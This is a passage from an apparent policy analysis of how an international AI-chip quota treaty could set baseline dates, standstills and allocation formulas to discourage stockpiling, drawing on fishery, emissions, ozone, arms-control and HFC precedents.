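They can see only the first term. The others depend on invoices, delivery notes and customs records, which matter more the faster the stock has grown. Suppose a country has 10 million chips today and its stock has grown 2.6-fold in a year. It had about 3.8 million a year ago and, if it disposed of none, has acquired 6.2 million since. If the records misstate acquisitions by 10%, the estimate of the old holding is wrong by about 16%. If the date is two years back and the stock grew at the same rate in both years, the same 10% error makes the estimate wrong by nearly 60%.

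Disposals are the easiest claims to fake. A party could say that it scrapped 200,000 chips last spring, and no inspection could prove that the chips never existed. Inspectors could require serial numbers and ask the manufacturer whether it sold those chips to the party, but chips bought second-hand or from smugglers may have no reliable history.

If manufacturers' records show when each chip left the factory, inspectors can exclude every chip made after the baseline date. They would still need to establish who owned the older chips on that date, because a party that bought used chips afterwards would have a reason to claim it had owned them all along.

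## Would a backdated baseline stop the rush?

A backdated baseline would stop most of the rush if buyers did not expect it and were sure nobody would change it later. Neither condition is easy to meet. Chip stocks are also growing so fast that a freeze based on holdings two years ago would leave most of today's chips without permits. Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by using the old date only to set each country's share of a total chosen separately.

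### Why a past date removes the reason to buy

Suppose negotiators announce in January 2027 that quotas will follow the chips each country held in January 2026. A chip bought after the announcement adds nothing to any country's baseline. In the earlier formula, p (the chance that a purchase earns quota) falls to zero, leaving the buyer with only the loss on the hardware.

That holds only if buyers believe the date will stand. If they think negotiators may later move it to 2028, a chip bought in 2027 could still earn quota:

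p = chance of a quota × chance that the date moves past the purchase

In the earlier example, a country with 15% of the world's chips broke even at a p of 0.235 on a chip it had no other reason to buy, and at 0.07 on a chip it would have bought a few months later anyway. If a quota is certain, buyers must be about 76% sure of the date before they stop buying surplus chips, and 93% sure before they stop ordering early. If the quota has only a 30% chance of happening, buyers who are 76% sure of the date will stop ordering early too.

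### What happens when buyers expect backdating

Negotiators can surprise buyers with a backdated baseline only once. After that, any country that expects a new round of quotas will assume the next baseline date will also be in the past, and will buy chips before the talks begin.

With a backdated baseline, a chip counts only if its owner bought it before the date negotiators eventually choose. The rush should therefore start earlier but be weaker, because fewer people expect a treaty three years before it is signed than one year before. In the invented example below, buyers think there is a 50% chance that negotiators will set the date 36 months before signing, a 30% chance that they will set it 18 months before, and a 20% chance that they will not backdate.

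| Months before signing | Chance buyers give to a quota | Chance the purchase counts if there is one | p with backdating | p without backdating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

Without backdating, the country with 15% would buy surplus chips two years before signing and again a year later. Backdating would stop it from buying them at any of the three times, but ordering chips early would still be worthwhile at all three.

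Much of the benefit comes from buyers not knowing how far back the date will go. If negotiators always went back exactly 18 months, a chip bought 24 months before signing would be sure to count, p would return to 0.40, and buyers would just have an earlier deadline. Experience could also make buyers expect quotas sooner. If they thought a quota had a 30% chance instead of 20% at 40 months before signing, they would start buying surplus chips then.

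Late buyers will press negotiators to reopen the date, and the quota rule affects whether anyone resists them. Under a freeze, moving the date a year later multiplies the average quota by 2.6 at the current growth rate and reduces no country's quota. Each country can gain by agreeing, even though the cap they all wanted disappears. Under a share rule, a later date moves quota from countries whose share has fallen to countries whose share has grown, so the first group has a reason to defend the old date.

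### How US fishery managers defend their dates

American fishery managers have the most experience with this problem, because their regional councils often announce control dates when they start discussing quotas. In the western Gulf of Alaska, the council chose 1 March 2013 because most fishing there finishes by then each year, and officials published the notice soon afterwards. The Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal, explains that this timing gave fishers no chance to speculate beforehand and did not penalise fishing between the date and the notice.

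A control date can take months to be published. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of Control Dates for PFMC Fisheries* (2024) lists a control date of 23 June 2014 for boats that catch swordfish and thresher sharks in drift nets. The council chose the date after discussions at its meeting that month, but the notice did not appear until 28 October. Anyone who had not followed the meeting could have fished for four months without knowing that this fishing might never count.

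A control date is only a warning. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* states that the council may choose a different date or decide not to set limits. This makes a date easy to announce early, but it also lets late entrants hope they won't be excluded.

A dispute over one of these dates, in the US West Coast fishery for Pacific whiting, lasted more than a decade. According to Judge Ikuta's opinion in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016), the National Marine Fisheries Service announced in January 2004 that fishing after 6 November 2003 might not count toward quotas. The regional council took more than five years to write the plan, and quotas began in 2011. Boats received quota based on their catches up to 2003, and processors received it based on the fish they processed up to 2004.

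Fishing companies sued, arguing that more recent years should count. They won at first, and a judge told the Service to reconsider because it had not properly explained why boats and factories had different end dates. Officials considered four options, including counting catches up to 2007 or 2010, and the council heard more than seven hours of public testimony. In 2013 the Service kept the old dates. Pacific Dawn, one of the companies, sued again with a fish processor and lost on appeal in 2016.

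The Service gave two reasons for refusing to move the date. If councils regularly abandoned control dates, each new announcement would encourage more fishing. Moving the date would also reward owners who had speculated and disadvantage those who had heeded the warning. The first reason applies equally to chips, since every country that saw one date moved would expect the next to be moved too.

It is less clear whether the control date restrained fishing. Pacific Dawn and the processor were much more active in the years just before 2010 than before the cut-off, though they may have found whiting worth catching without any extra quota. The Service found that counting later years would have made only a modest difference to most participants' quotas. That is consistent with the control date having worked, but the limited number of permits available to newcomers and the existing yearly catch limit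 for the whole fleet could also explain it.

An earlier case involved halibut and sablefish off Alaska. Owners and leaseholders qualified for quota if their boats landed either fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990, but the government did not issue the final rule until November 1993. One plaintiff had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and in 1992, but had caught salmon in the three qualifying years. The court upheld the rule because counting later years would have encouraged people to buy boats and fish just to earn quota. But Judge Kleinfeld (1996), in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*, wrote that the delay "pushed the limits of reasonableness". The government had taken 379 days to complete a step that the law said should take about 110. According to the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, the quotas began in 1995, and critics complained that four years of fishing had earned them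 nothing.

Some control dates are never followed by a limit. The council for Alaska announced one for charter halibut boats in 1993, and the Federal Register (2006) was still describing the discussions 13 years later. A compute treaty could take as long, and a 13-year-old chip count would be useless for dividing modern computing power.

These cases show that a date can survive years of pressure when one government sets it and the courts back that government. A fishing company that disliked its quota could only sue. Chip negotiators would have no court to uphold the date, and China or the United States could refuse to sign.

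### Sulphur permits and the Kyoto surplus

Congress created the US Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. The U.S. Code sets the baseline for older generating units at their average yearly fuel use from 1985 to 1987. Those years had already passed, so companies could not raise their baselines by burning more coal. Officials took the figures from forms that power companies had already filed with the Department of Energy, so they did not have to ask for new figures as European governments later did.

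Companies could still influence the formula. From 2000, the basic allocation for many units was

permits a year = baseline × 1.2 ÷ 2,000

The baseline is in millions of British thermal units (mmBtu) of heat, 1.2 is the pounds of sulphur dioxide allowed per mmBtu, and dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. Another clause of the U.S. Code gives extra permits to some units that ran below 60% of capacity in the baseline years, crediting them with half the gap. For example, a unit that could burn 10 million mmBtu of fuel a year but ran at 40% of capacity has a baseline of 4 million mmBtu and gets 2,400 permits. It ran 2 million mmBtu short of the 60% level, so the clause credits it with another 1 million mmBtu, which adds 600 permits.

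Another provision covers units that mostly burned lignite, a low-grade coal, in states that met a particular air-quality condition on 1 July 1989. This description is so narrow that it can have fitted only a few plants. Power companies also fought the Environmental Protection Agency over how to calculate the emission rate each unit was allowed in 1985. Backdating had led companies to compete through lobbying instead of fuel use, which was an improvement because lobbying wastes money but does not add sulphur to the air.

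A backdated baseline can leave a party that has since shrunk with more rights than it needs, as happened under the Kyoto Protocol. In 1997, countries agreed to emissions limits for 2008–12, measured against their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine accepted limits equal to their 1990 levels, but Soviet industry had collapsed since then. By the time the limits applied, Russia's emissions were about a third below the 1990 level and Ukraine's were less than half of it. Both had billions of tonnes of spare emission rights, which critics called "hot air", and Ukraine sold some to Japan.

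The date was only part of the cause. In 1997 negotiators already knew about the collapse and could have set lower percentages, but they wanted both countries in the treaty. Several other former communist countries negotiated different base years, including Poland, which used 1988, and Hungary, which used the average of 1985 to 1987, when their industries were still running at full strength. Although a party can't change its past emissions, it can argue for the base year that suits it best. In chip talks, each country would want the date on which its share of the world's chips was highest.

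| Programme | Baseline period | Rule agreed | What parties did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur permits | 1985–87 | 1990 | Lobbied over the formula |
| Montreal Protocol | 1986 | 1987 | Used an exception for plants under way |
| Alaskan halibut and sablefish | 1988–90 | 1993 | Sued and lost |
| Kyoto Protocol | Mostly 1990 | 1997 | Sold some surplus rights |
| Pacific whiting (boats) | 1994–2003 | 2010 | Sued, won a review, then lost |

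### The Montreal clause for unfinished plants

The original Montreal Protocol based its limits on each country's production and consumption of ozone-damaging gases in 1986. Countries signed it on 16 September 1987, less than nine months after that year ended. Even so, the Soviet Union had already put new factories into its five-year plan and wanted them counted in its baseline.

Under Article 2(6) of the *Montreal Protocol*, a country could add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 production if

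- the plant was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987;
- national legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987;
- the country finished it by 31 December 1990; and
- the extra production did not raise the country's yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The second condition prevented a rush for contracts. A company following the negotiations in the summer of 1987 could have signed a building contract that August, but it could not have added the plant to a law passed the previous year. The last condition ruled out countries such as the United States, which already used well over 0.5 kilograms per person. Developing countries had their own rules and could not use the clause.

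A similar clause for data centres could easily let in more computing power than the baseline. Large data centres take so long to build that most of the chips that start running in the next two years will go into sites already under way. At 2.6-fold growth a year, admitting all of those chips would raise the total to nearly seven times the stock at signing. The Montreal clause allowed more than two years, giving builders 39 months to finish.

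A chip treaty would therefore need a shorter deadline, perhaps 12 months, and a stricter definition of "contracted for". Buyers can cancel chip orders, and an owner could use a contract for an empty building to claim almost any number of chips. Negotiators could count only the chips that the owner had already paid for, up to the number that the power supply on the site's building permit could run. Requiring a permit from before the talks began would serve the same purpose as Montreal's legislation rule.

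A per-person ceiling would be much harder to agree on. Suppose 14 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, the middle of Epoch AI's range. If countries held them in proportion to past sales, the United States had about 30 for every 1,000 people and China had about one. A ceiling of 10 per 1,000 would let China add more than 12 million from unfinished sites and the United States none. China might like that ceiling, but the United States would probably want it removed.

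### What an old date costs when stocks multiply

Under a freeze, a backdated quota covers only the chips that existed on the old date. If the world's chip stock triples every year, holdings 24 months ago were one-ninth of today's, so a baseline from that date would require owners to switch off eight of every nine chips. The table applies the earlier growth formula in reverse.

| Baseline date | Quotas as a share of today's stock, 2.6-fold growth | Quotas as a share of today's stock, threefold growth |
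|---|---|---|
| 6 months ago | 62% | 58% |
| 12 months ago | 38% | 33% |
| 24 months ago | 15% | 11% |
| 36 months ago | 6% | 4% |

The size of the 89% cut would be an accidental result of the baseline date, though people who think AI development is already too dangerous may see the cut as an advantage. A government that wanted to cut computing power by that much should argue for it directly. If it only wanted to prevent stockpiling, it would be giving up far too much computing power.

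Under a share rule, negotiators would choose the cap separately and use holdings on the past date only to divide it. If every country's stock has grown at the same rate since then, backdating doesn't change any country's share. If growth rates differ, countries whose stocks have grown more slowly than the world's get larger shares under the old date.

In the next example, the world's stock of chips has grown from 10 million to 90 million in 24 months. Negotiators cap it at 90 million, so the total does not have to fall.

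| Country | Holding 24 months ago (millions) | Holding today (millions) | Quota with today's date (millions) | Quota with the old date (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 65 | 65 | 72 |
| B | 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 13.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Country C, which has built quickly, gets permits for less than half its chips. Country A gets 7 million more permits than it has chips, a surplus like Russia's but smaller, and could sell the extra permits to C at a high price. Under a backdated freeze, the three countries would have had quotas of only 8, 1.5 and 0.5 million.

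The backdated baseline might suit China if its chip stock grew more slowly than the world's, as in the earlier example. China could still object if it expected its own chip factories to reverse that trend, since the baseline would never include the chips they went on to make.

### Who loses, and whether that is fair

An old baseline date would hurt countries and companies that expanded late. A Gulf state opening its first large data centres would get almost no quota for them, even if it planned them years ago. If a government divided its national quota by past holdings, a new AI company would get less than its older rivals. Lenders that financed the new sites would also lose money, since a cluster without permits earns nothing.

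Supporters of an old date can argue that it protects countries that held back because they worried about AI or obeyed a warning. They can also argue that it limits concentration, since in the whiting dispute the Service found that the older dates spread quota among more owners and coastal towns.

The argument against backdating is that most of the recent buyers were not buying to gain quota. Over 12 months at current growth, ordinary purchases account for 62% of the final stock, while the rush estimated earlier would raise that stock by about 5%. A freeze backdated by a year would therefore deny permits to roughly 12 chips bought for ordinary reasons for every one bought to gain quota. That seems a poor trade-off, though a share rule would reduce the harm considerably.

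Old dates can also reward people who have left the business. Pacific Dawn told Courthouse News that 34 permits had gone to companies that "abandoned" whiting in 2003. That was almost a fifth of the permits that earned quota. The Service replied that most of those owners had fished elsewhere or held the permits as investments, and that only 1.5% of permits were truly inactive. This reply addresses only part of the complaint, because an owner who keeps a permit as an investment still gains from the work of people who kept fishing.

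Another objection is that a backdated quota would be retroactive, meaning it would change the consequences of something people have already done. It could make a chip illegal to run, though it would not punish anyone for having bought it. Buyers would have a weak complaint if they had ignored a public warning, and a much stronger one if they had received none. But an unannounced date is also the hardest for buyers to plan around.

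The best compromise is probably a baseline date on or just before the day of the announcement, as Hughes chose for smaller warships at Washington in 1921. Nobody could rush to buy chips before a date that had already passed, and few people would have spent much money since then. The United States and China could announce the date before agreeing on anything else and warn that chips acquired after it might not count. They would have to announce it before news of the talks leaked, then finish the talks quickly enough for the date to remain tolerable.

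The whiting rules suggest another way to make a backdated baseline less harsh. Factories got a later end date because their owners had not known that the control date might apply to them, and some had invested before the announcement but only began processing fish in 2003 or 2004. The Service also thought factory owners were less likely to speculate, since a factory on shore can't move between fisheries as a boat can. Data-centre buildings are fixed in place like the factories, but chips can be moved, so a treaty could compensate owners for buildings they started before the announcement and still refuse to count chips they bought afterwards.

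### The SALT I freeze and unfinished missiles

A past baseline date becomes harder to defend and verify as the talks continue. If negotiations last 18 months and stocks grow 2.6-fold a year, holdings on the opening day will be only 24% of holdings at signing. A standstill, a promise not to add capacity during the talks, would keep the two figures close. It would also stop countries from building extra chips to gain bargaining power, which backdating alone would not prevent.

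The best-known precedent is the 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze their long-range missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a longer treaty. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had suggested an earlier standstill to the Soviet ambassador in January 1971, under which neither side would start new land-based missiles until they had a formal agreement. The two countries signed one 16 months later. In 16 months, today's stock of AI chips would grow to about 3.7 times its current size.

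The text, which Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, set different rules for land and sea. Neither side could start building more fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, five weeks after signing. Each side could keep the submarines it had in service or under construction on the day of signing. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the resulting limits.

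| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its starting level at sea only by dismantling one older launcher for each one it added. The Soviet Union could therefore add 210 submarine tubes by retiring 210 older launchers.

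Counting unfinished submarines favoured the country that was building them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that May, put Soviet production at eight or nine submarines a year and predicted that without a freeze, the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years. The notes defend the agreement, so that forecast may be high. But a limit of 62 still restricted the Soviet Union more than a limit of 44 restricted the United States, which had 41 and no plans for more until the late 1970s.

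The freeze left several gaps. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and *SALT Treaties* attributes much of the continued build-up to this gap. It did not cover mobile land-based missiles, so the United States declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet Union claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new Soviet silos among the alleged breaches. The dispute was over whether the silos were for missiles or launch control.

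Each gap probably has an equivalent for chips. A freeze on the number of chips would let owners swap old ones for faster ones. American companies could expand in allied countries that had not joined the standstill. Inspectors might find a new building with heavy cooling and have to decide whether its owner intended it for AI or ordinary cloud services.

### What would breach a chip standstill

A ban on new construction, the rule SALT I used for missile silos, would do very little to limit chip stockpiling at first, because companies could keep filling sites they had already started building. A chip standstill would have to limit installation and delivery as well as construction.

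| Action during the standstill | Breach? |
|---|---|
| Starting a new AI data centre | Yes |
| Finishing a building begun earlier | No, if it stays empty |
| Installing new chips in a finished building | Yes, unless they replace others |
| Replacing a broken chip with an equally fast one | No, if the owner destroys the old one |
| Replacing old chips one for one with faster ones | Yes, if total H100-equivalents rise |
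| Taking delivery of chips and storing them | Yes, unless inspectors seal them |
| Renting chips that already run elsewhere | Only if the treaty counts chips by user |
| Moving a cluster to another country | Yes for the host, if the treaty counts by location |
| Building clusters through a foreign subsidiary | Yes |
| Running existing chips for longer hours | No |

Chip factories would keep producing during the talks, and stopping them would be expensive. Makers could put new chips into sealed storage that counted towards nobody's baseline, but somebody would have to pay for them. A weaker standstill could allow ordinary deliveries and ban only the excess. The 1979 SALT II treaty (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) had a rule of this kind, which restricted stored missiles and barred each side from having more weapons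 under construction than a normal schedule required. But the normal schedule for AI chips is 2.6-fold growth a year, so allowing ordinary deliveries would undo most of the standstill.

A full six-month standstill would leave the world's stock 38% below where it would otherwise have been. Washington might accept this, since the United States would keep its lead. China would have to stop while behind, and could reasonably fear that a temporary limit would become permanent. SALT I, for example, expired in 1977, but in 1982 President Reagan decided not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 173*. He did so despite serious reservations about its inequities.

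A firm expiry date for the standstill would give China some protection and put pressure on both sides to finish the talks. But buyers would also know when they could start again, and they might order chips months ahead for delivery on the first day after it ended. Negotiators could discourage this by agreeing at the start that chips delivered after the standstill would not count towards the baseline either, even if the talks overran.

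## Would discounting late purchases or changing the formula work?

A discount on late purchases could stop countries from buying chips just to raise their quotas, but only if it were steep, began without warning and applied to a small part of the world's stock. Basing quotas partly on population or GDP would weaken the incentive more reliably, and a worldwide auction would remove it. Both would leave the United States worse off, and it has the most chips and could block the treaty.

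### How steep the discount must be

The late-purchase weight, w, is the fraction at which a chip counts if a country acquired it shortly before the baseline date. A weight of 1 gives an ordinary baseline, and a weight of 0 gives a backdated one. Under a share rule,

quota = C × (old chips + w × late chips) ÷ W

where C is the cap and W is the world's stock with late chips discounted in the same way. One more late chip earns w × (C/W)(1 − s) units of quota, where s is the country's share of W. Buying for quota stops paying once the expected value of those units falls to c − u, the loss on the hardware. That happens at a weight of

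w* = (c − u) ÷ [p × r × (C/W)(1 − s)]

where p is again the chance of the quota and r the permit value. In the earlier example, the country with 15% of the world's chips loses $10,000 on each surplus chip, and a permit is worth $50,000. If the quota is certain and the cap equals W, then w* is 10,000 ÷ 42,500, or about 0.24. The table also covers chips that a country would have bought anyway and orders a few months early, at a cost of $3,000 each.

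| Purchase | Quota certain | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus chip, country with 15% | 0.24 | 0.47 | No discount needed |
| Surplus chip, country with 75% | 0.80 | No discount needed | No discount needed |
| Chip ordered early, country with 15% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Chip ordered early, country with 75% | 0.24 | 0.48 | No discount needed |

At a 20% chance, the formula gives 1.18 for the first row. The country would not buy surplus chips even if they counted in full.

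Negotiators should probably plan as if the quota were certain, because p will be close to 1 by the time a treaty is ready to sign. A weight of 0.24 would then stop surplus purchases but leave early orders very profitable. Stopping early orders too would take a weight of 0.07, which is almost the same as backdating the baseline.

The threshold also depends on the permit value, which nobody knows. In the Plan A scenario, a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, and the review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts an even higher price. If a chip permit were worth $200,000, the threshold would fall from 0.24 to 0.06.

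### Why the discount partly cancels out

These thresholds assume that the cap equals the weighted stock, which is smaller than the number of chips in the world. If negotiators instead set the cap at the actual stock, so that the total need not fall, part of the discount cancels out because it shrinks both a country's weighted holding and everyone else's, and the country's quota depends on their relative size.

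Suppose the discount covers the last 12 months, during which the world's stock grew 2.6-fold. Of every 100 chips, 38 are old and 62 are late. If each late chip counts as 0.24 of a chip, the weighted stock (W) is about 53, so with a cap (C) of 100, C/W is about 1.9. One late chip then adds about 0.38 of a unit to the quota of the country with 15%, compared with 0.85 without a discount. The 76% discount therefore cuts the reward by only 55%.

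To stop surplus purchases when the quota is certain, the weight on late purchases would have to be 0.16 if the discount covered six months, 0.10 for 12 months and 0.04 for 24. If every chip in the world were bought late, any weight would cancel out.

Under a freeze, each country's quota depends only on its own chips, so nothing cancels. Counting late purchases at a weight of 0.20 would be enough to discourage stockpiling. But the cap would shrink along with the weighted stock, and with a 12-month discount countries would have to switch off about half their chips.

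### A sudden cut-off or a gradual fall

With a sudden cut-off, chips bought up to a certain date count in full, and those bought later count at a low weight. Buyers who know the date in advance will rush to buy before it.

Suppose a country plans to receive 100,000 chips every month. Full quota for one chip is worth $8,500 to it, which is the figure for the country with 15% when the chance of a quota is 20%. Each month of early delivery costs it $1,000 a chip in interest and missed price cuts. The baseline date is the end of month 12, and the cap equals the weighted stock.

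| Rule | Chips it wants in month 6 | Chips it wants in month 12 | Months with no deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 100,000 | 900,000 | 13–20 |
| Weight drops from 1 to 0.24 after month 6 | 900,000 | 0 | 7–14 |
| Weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 12 months | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |

Without a discount, the baseline date acts as a cut-off, and the country brings forward eight months of orders. Adding a cut-off at month 6 causes the same rush six months earlier. Steadily reducing how much later purchases count prevents a rush, because delaying a purchase by a month costs about $700 in expected quota but saves $1,000.

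The margin is small, though. Setting the cap at the real stock would raise the cost of a month's delay to about $1,100, enough to make ordering early worthwhile. If the quota were certain, a month's delay would cost at least $3,500, so the country would want all its chips at the start. To prevent that, the weight would have to fall over about three and a half years, and most of that period would have to be in the past, where nobody can change when a chip was bought.

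Announcing a cut-off in advance can even be worse than having no discount. If the cap equals the real stock, the quota taken from late chips goes to older ones. In the 12-month example, the buyer would get 1.6 units of quota for a chip acquired just before the cut-off, instead of 0.85. Negotiators should therefore announce a cut-off only on the day it takes effect.

Signing a treaty first and settling the quotas later would give buyers plenty of warning. The reviewer of Plan A suggests doing this for robots, leaving their cap out of the main deal for a year or two. If parties expected the eventual cap to be based on existing numbers, they could spend that time building more robots.

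### Should the date belong to the chip or its owner?

A treaty could date a chip by when it was made or by when its current owner acquired it. Each option leaves different ways to avoid the discount.

| Trick | Dated by manufacture | Dated by acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Buying older chips | Works, since they keep their full weight | Fails, since they count as late |
| Buying a whole company | Works if its chips are old | Works, since the company still owns them |
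| Giving a false date | Hard if the maker keeps good records | Easier, since buyer and seller can both lie |
| Leasing older chips | Works if quotas go to users | Fails if the lease counts as an acquisition |

Buying older chips moves quota from the seller's country to the buyer's. The seller's government would have reason to block the sale, but the company selling the chips might not care.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has dealt with similar problems in dividing up the right to make and import HFC refrigerant gases. Under the rule in EPA (2023), a company with its own import history can increase its claim by buying a newcomer and adding the newcomer's record to its own, once officials have checked what it bought.

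EPA's rule on dates is stricter. It counts a shipment as arriving when the ship docks, so a ship that waited offshore in December 2021 and docked in January 2022 needed a 2022 allowance. Chip inspectors could similarly use a date recorded by someone other than the buyer, such as the day the chip left the factory. A gradual discount would also reduce the reward for lying about dates. If a quota is certain and the cap equals the weighted stock, moving a chip's date by one day is worth about $32,000 at a sudden cut-off, but only $116 if the chip's weight falls steadily over 12 months.

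Even sworn records can be wrong. After EPA had calculated the national HFC baseline, one company admitted that its imports in 2011 and 2012 were far below the figures it had certified as accurate. EPA checked the new figures against invoices and customs data, and about ten other companies corrected theirs. Together, the revisions changed the baseline by less than 1%.

The best rule for dividing quotas between countries is probably to date each chip from when it last entered the country claiming it. Resale within a country would not affect a chip's weight, but an old chip newly bought from abroad would count as a late purchase. Taking over a foreign company, or renting its chips without moving them, would not increase a country's quota. Inspectors would need to match serial numbers to customs records, and smuggled chips would still be a problem.

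### What the discount costs late starters

In the backdating example, three countries' combined stock grew from 10 million to 90 million chips in 24 months, with a cap of 90 million. The table adds a weight of 0.24 for chips acquired in those months. All figures are in millions.

| Country | Chips today | Quota with late chips at 0.24 | Quota with a backdated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 66.8 | 72 |
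| B | 15 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| C | 10 | 8.6 | 4.5 |

Country C, which built fastest, loses 1.4 million permits with the discount and 5.5 million with full backdating. It loses less with the discount because almost 90% of the chips are late, so the weights mostly cancel out. For the same reason, the discount barely discourages late buying. One more late chip still earns country B 0.62 of a unit, compared with 0.83 without a discount. A lower weight would discourage late buying more, but country C would also lose more permits.

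As with backdating, much of this burden would fall on ordinary buyers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, including some $670 billion by the largest American technology companies. American firms would therefore own many of the discounted chips, but they also have plenty of older chips.

Discounting late purchases would disadvantage countries planning their first large clusters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge power" states develop frontier models together. Almost every chip in such a project would count as late.

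A reserve could soften this. EPA set aside some HFC allowances for newcomers, who received about 2.5% of the national cap in 2023. The same percentage of a 100-million-chip cap would be 2.5 million permits. If the treaty listed the recipients and their amounts, buying chips would not increase anyone's share of the reserve. EPA made the offer only once, which discouraged people from setting up new companies to claim allowances later.

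### Averaging over several years

American HFC allowances are the closest precedent for averaging. In December 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) introduced tradable allowances, which companies need for the HFCs they produce or import. For 2024–2028, the rule is

company's allowances = total available × company's average ÷ sum of all companies' averages

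Each company's average covers its three best years between 2011 and 2019, which need not be consecutive. This formula divides a fixed total, as the share rule for chips does.

EPA left out 2020 and 2021 partly because of the pandemic and partly because it believed companies had stockpiled. HFC imports in 2021 were about 2.15 times the 2020 level. The next largest yearly rise since 2011 was in 2015, when imports were about 1.67 times the previous year's level. Five companies accounted for about 97% of the net increase in 2021, and some companies with little or no import history started importing that year.

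Some importers replied that Congress had acted too suddenly for anyone to stockpile, and that they were meeting growing demand. EPA pointed out that the bill dated from 2018 and had a hearing in January 2020. The increase was concentrated in five companies, which is good evidence that it was not an ordinary recovery from the pandemic. This does not show how much they imported to earn allowances, because they could also profit by storing gas to sell once the limits began in 2022. One importer was still selling large stocks it had built up before the limits began.

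The importers also argued that averaging would correct for any single unusual year. EPA answered that averaging would make the problem worse if both 2020 and 2021 were among a company's best three years. IGas, an affected company, sued over the exclusion of 2020, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) rejected its case. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear another company's challenge to the rule, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*.

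For chips, averaging n yearly counts means that a chip bought just before the last count appears in only one of them. It earns

(1/n) × (C/W)(1 − s)

where W is now the world's average stock over the n counts. With three counts, 2.6-fold growth and a cap equal to today's stock, the country with 15% earns 0.55 of a unit from such a chip, compared with 0.85 from a single count. More years hardly help, because the early counts are so small that they add little to the average. Even with an unlimited number of counts, the chip would still earn 0.52.

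Letting each country choose its best three years would not help either, since a growing country's best years are its latest. The 2019 end date was the HFC baseline's main protection, so chip negotiators would gain more from copying that end date than from copying the average.

Another feature of EPA's rule worth copying is that, to receive allowances based on its history, a company must have produced or imported some HFCs in 2021 or 2022, in any amount. A chip treaty could similarly base quota sizes on old holdings and require only that recipients still run some chips. That would exclude owners who have left the business, whose inclusion was the main complaint about the whiting permits, without rewarding anyone for buying more chips.

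### Mixing holdings with population or GDP

A mixed formula gives holdings a weight a and some other measure the rest:

quota = C × [a × share of world chips + (1 − a) × share of GDP or population]

An extra chip adds a × (C/H)(1 − s) to a country's quota, where H is the world's stock. The factor a does not cancel out as a late-purchase weight does, because negotiators apply it after calculating each country's share. If a is a quarter, the reward for an extra chip falls to a quarter of what it would be without a.

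The table uses the 2025 estimates of chip holdings, and rounded shares of GDP (26% for the United States and 17% for China) and population (4% and 17%).

| Formula | US quota | Chinese quota | Everyone else | China's gain from one extra chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings only | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Half holdings, half GDP | 50% | 16% | 34% | 0.43 |
| Half holdings, half population | 40% | 16% | 44% | 0.43 |
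| A quarter holdings, the rest GDP | 38% | 17% | 45% | 0.21 |

China's quota hardly changes, because its shares of chips, population and output are all about the same. Almost all the quota that the United States loses goes to countries other than China. China would gain more if its share of chips is smaller than the 2025 estimates suggest. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. At 10 to 1, with other countries still holding 10%, China would have 8% of the chips, and the half-GDP formula would give it 13% of the quota.

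No country can grow its population or economy much in the months before a baseline date. Countries would argue instead about how to measure GDP, because adjusting for local prices raises China's share and lowers America's.

Another option is to tie a party's limit to something it does not control. According to AI Frontiers, a US rule from January 2026 lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200 chips as Nvidia sells in the United States. China cannot raise its limit by buying more chips. But Nvidia can sell one more chip in China for every two it sells in the United States, so it gains from higher American sales. The total is also hard to predict. CNAS (2026) estimates that China could obtain computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s under the rule, or 2.3 million if officials allowed every eligible type of chip.

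### Auctioning the permits

If one auction sold permits to every country, past holdings would not count, so an extra chip would earn no quota. Plan A comes close to this within each country. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), selling permits and paying the proceeds to citizens works like a tax on computers and robots that funds a basic income. It is harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies pay before they build. But if quotas were divided between countries according to their holdings, governments would still have reason to stockpile.

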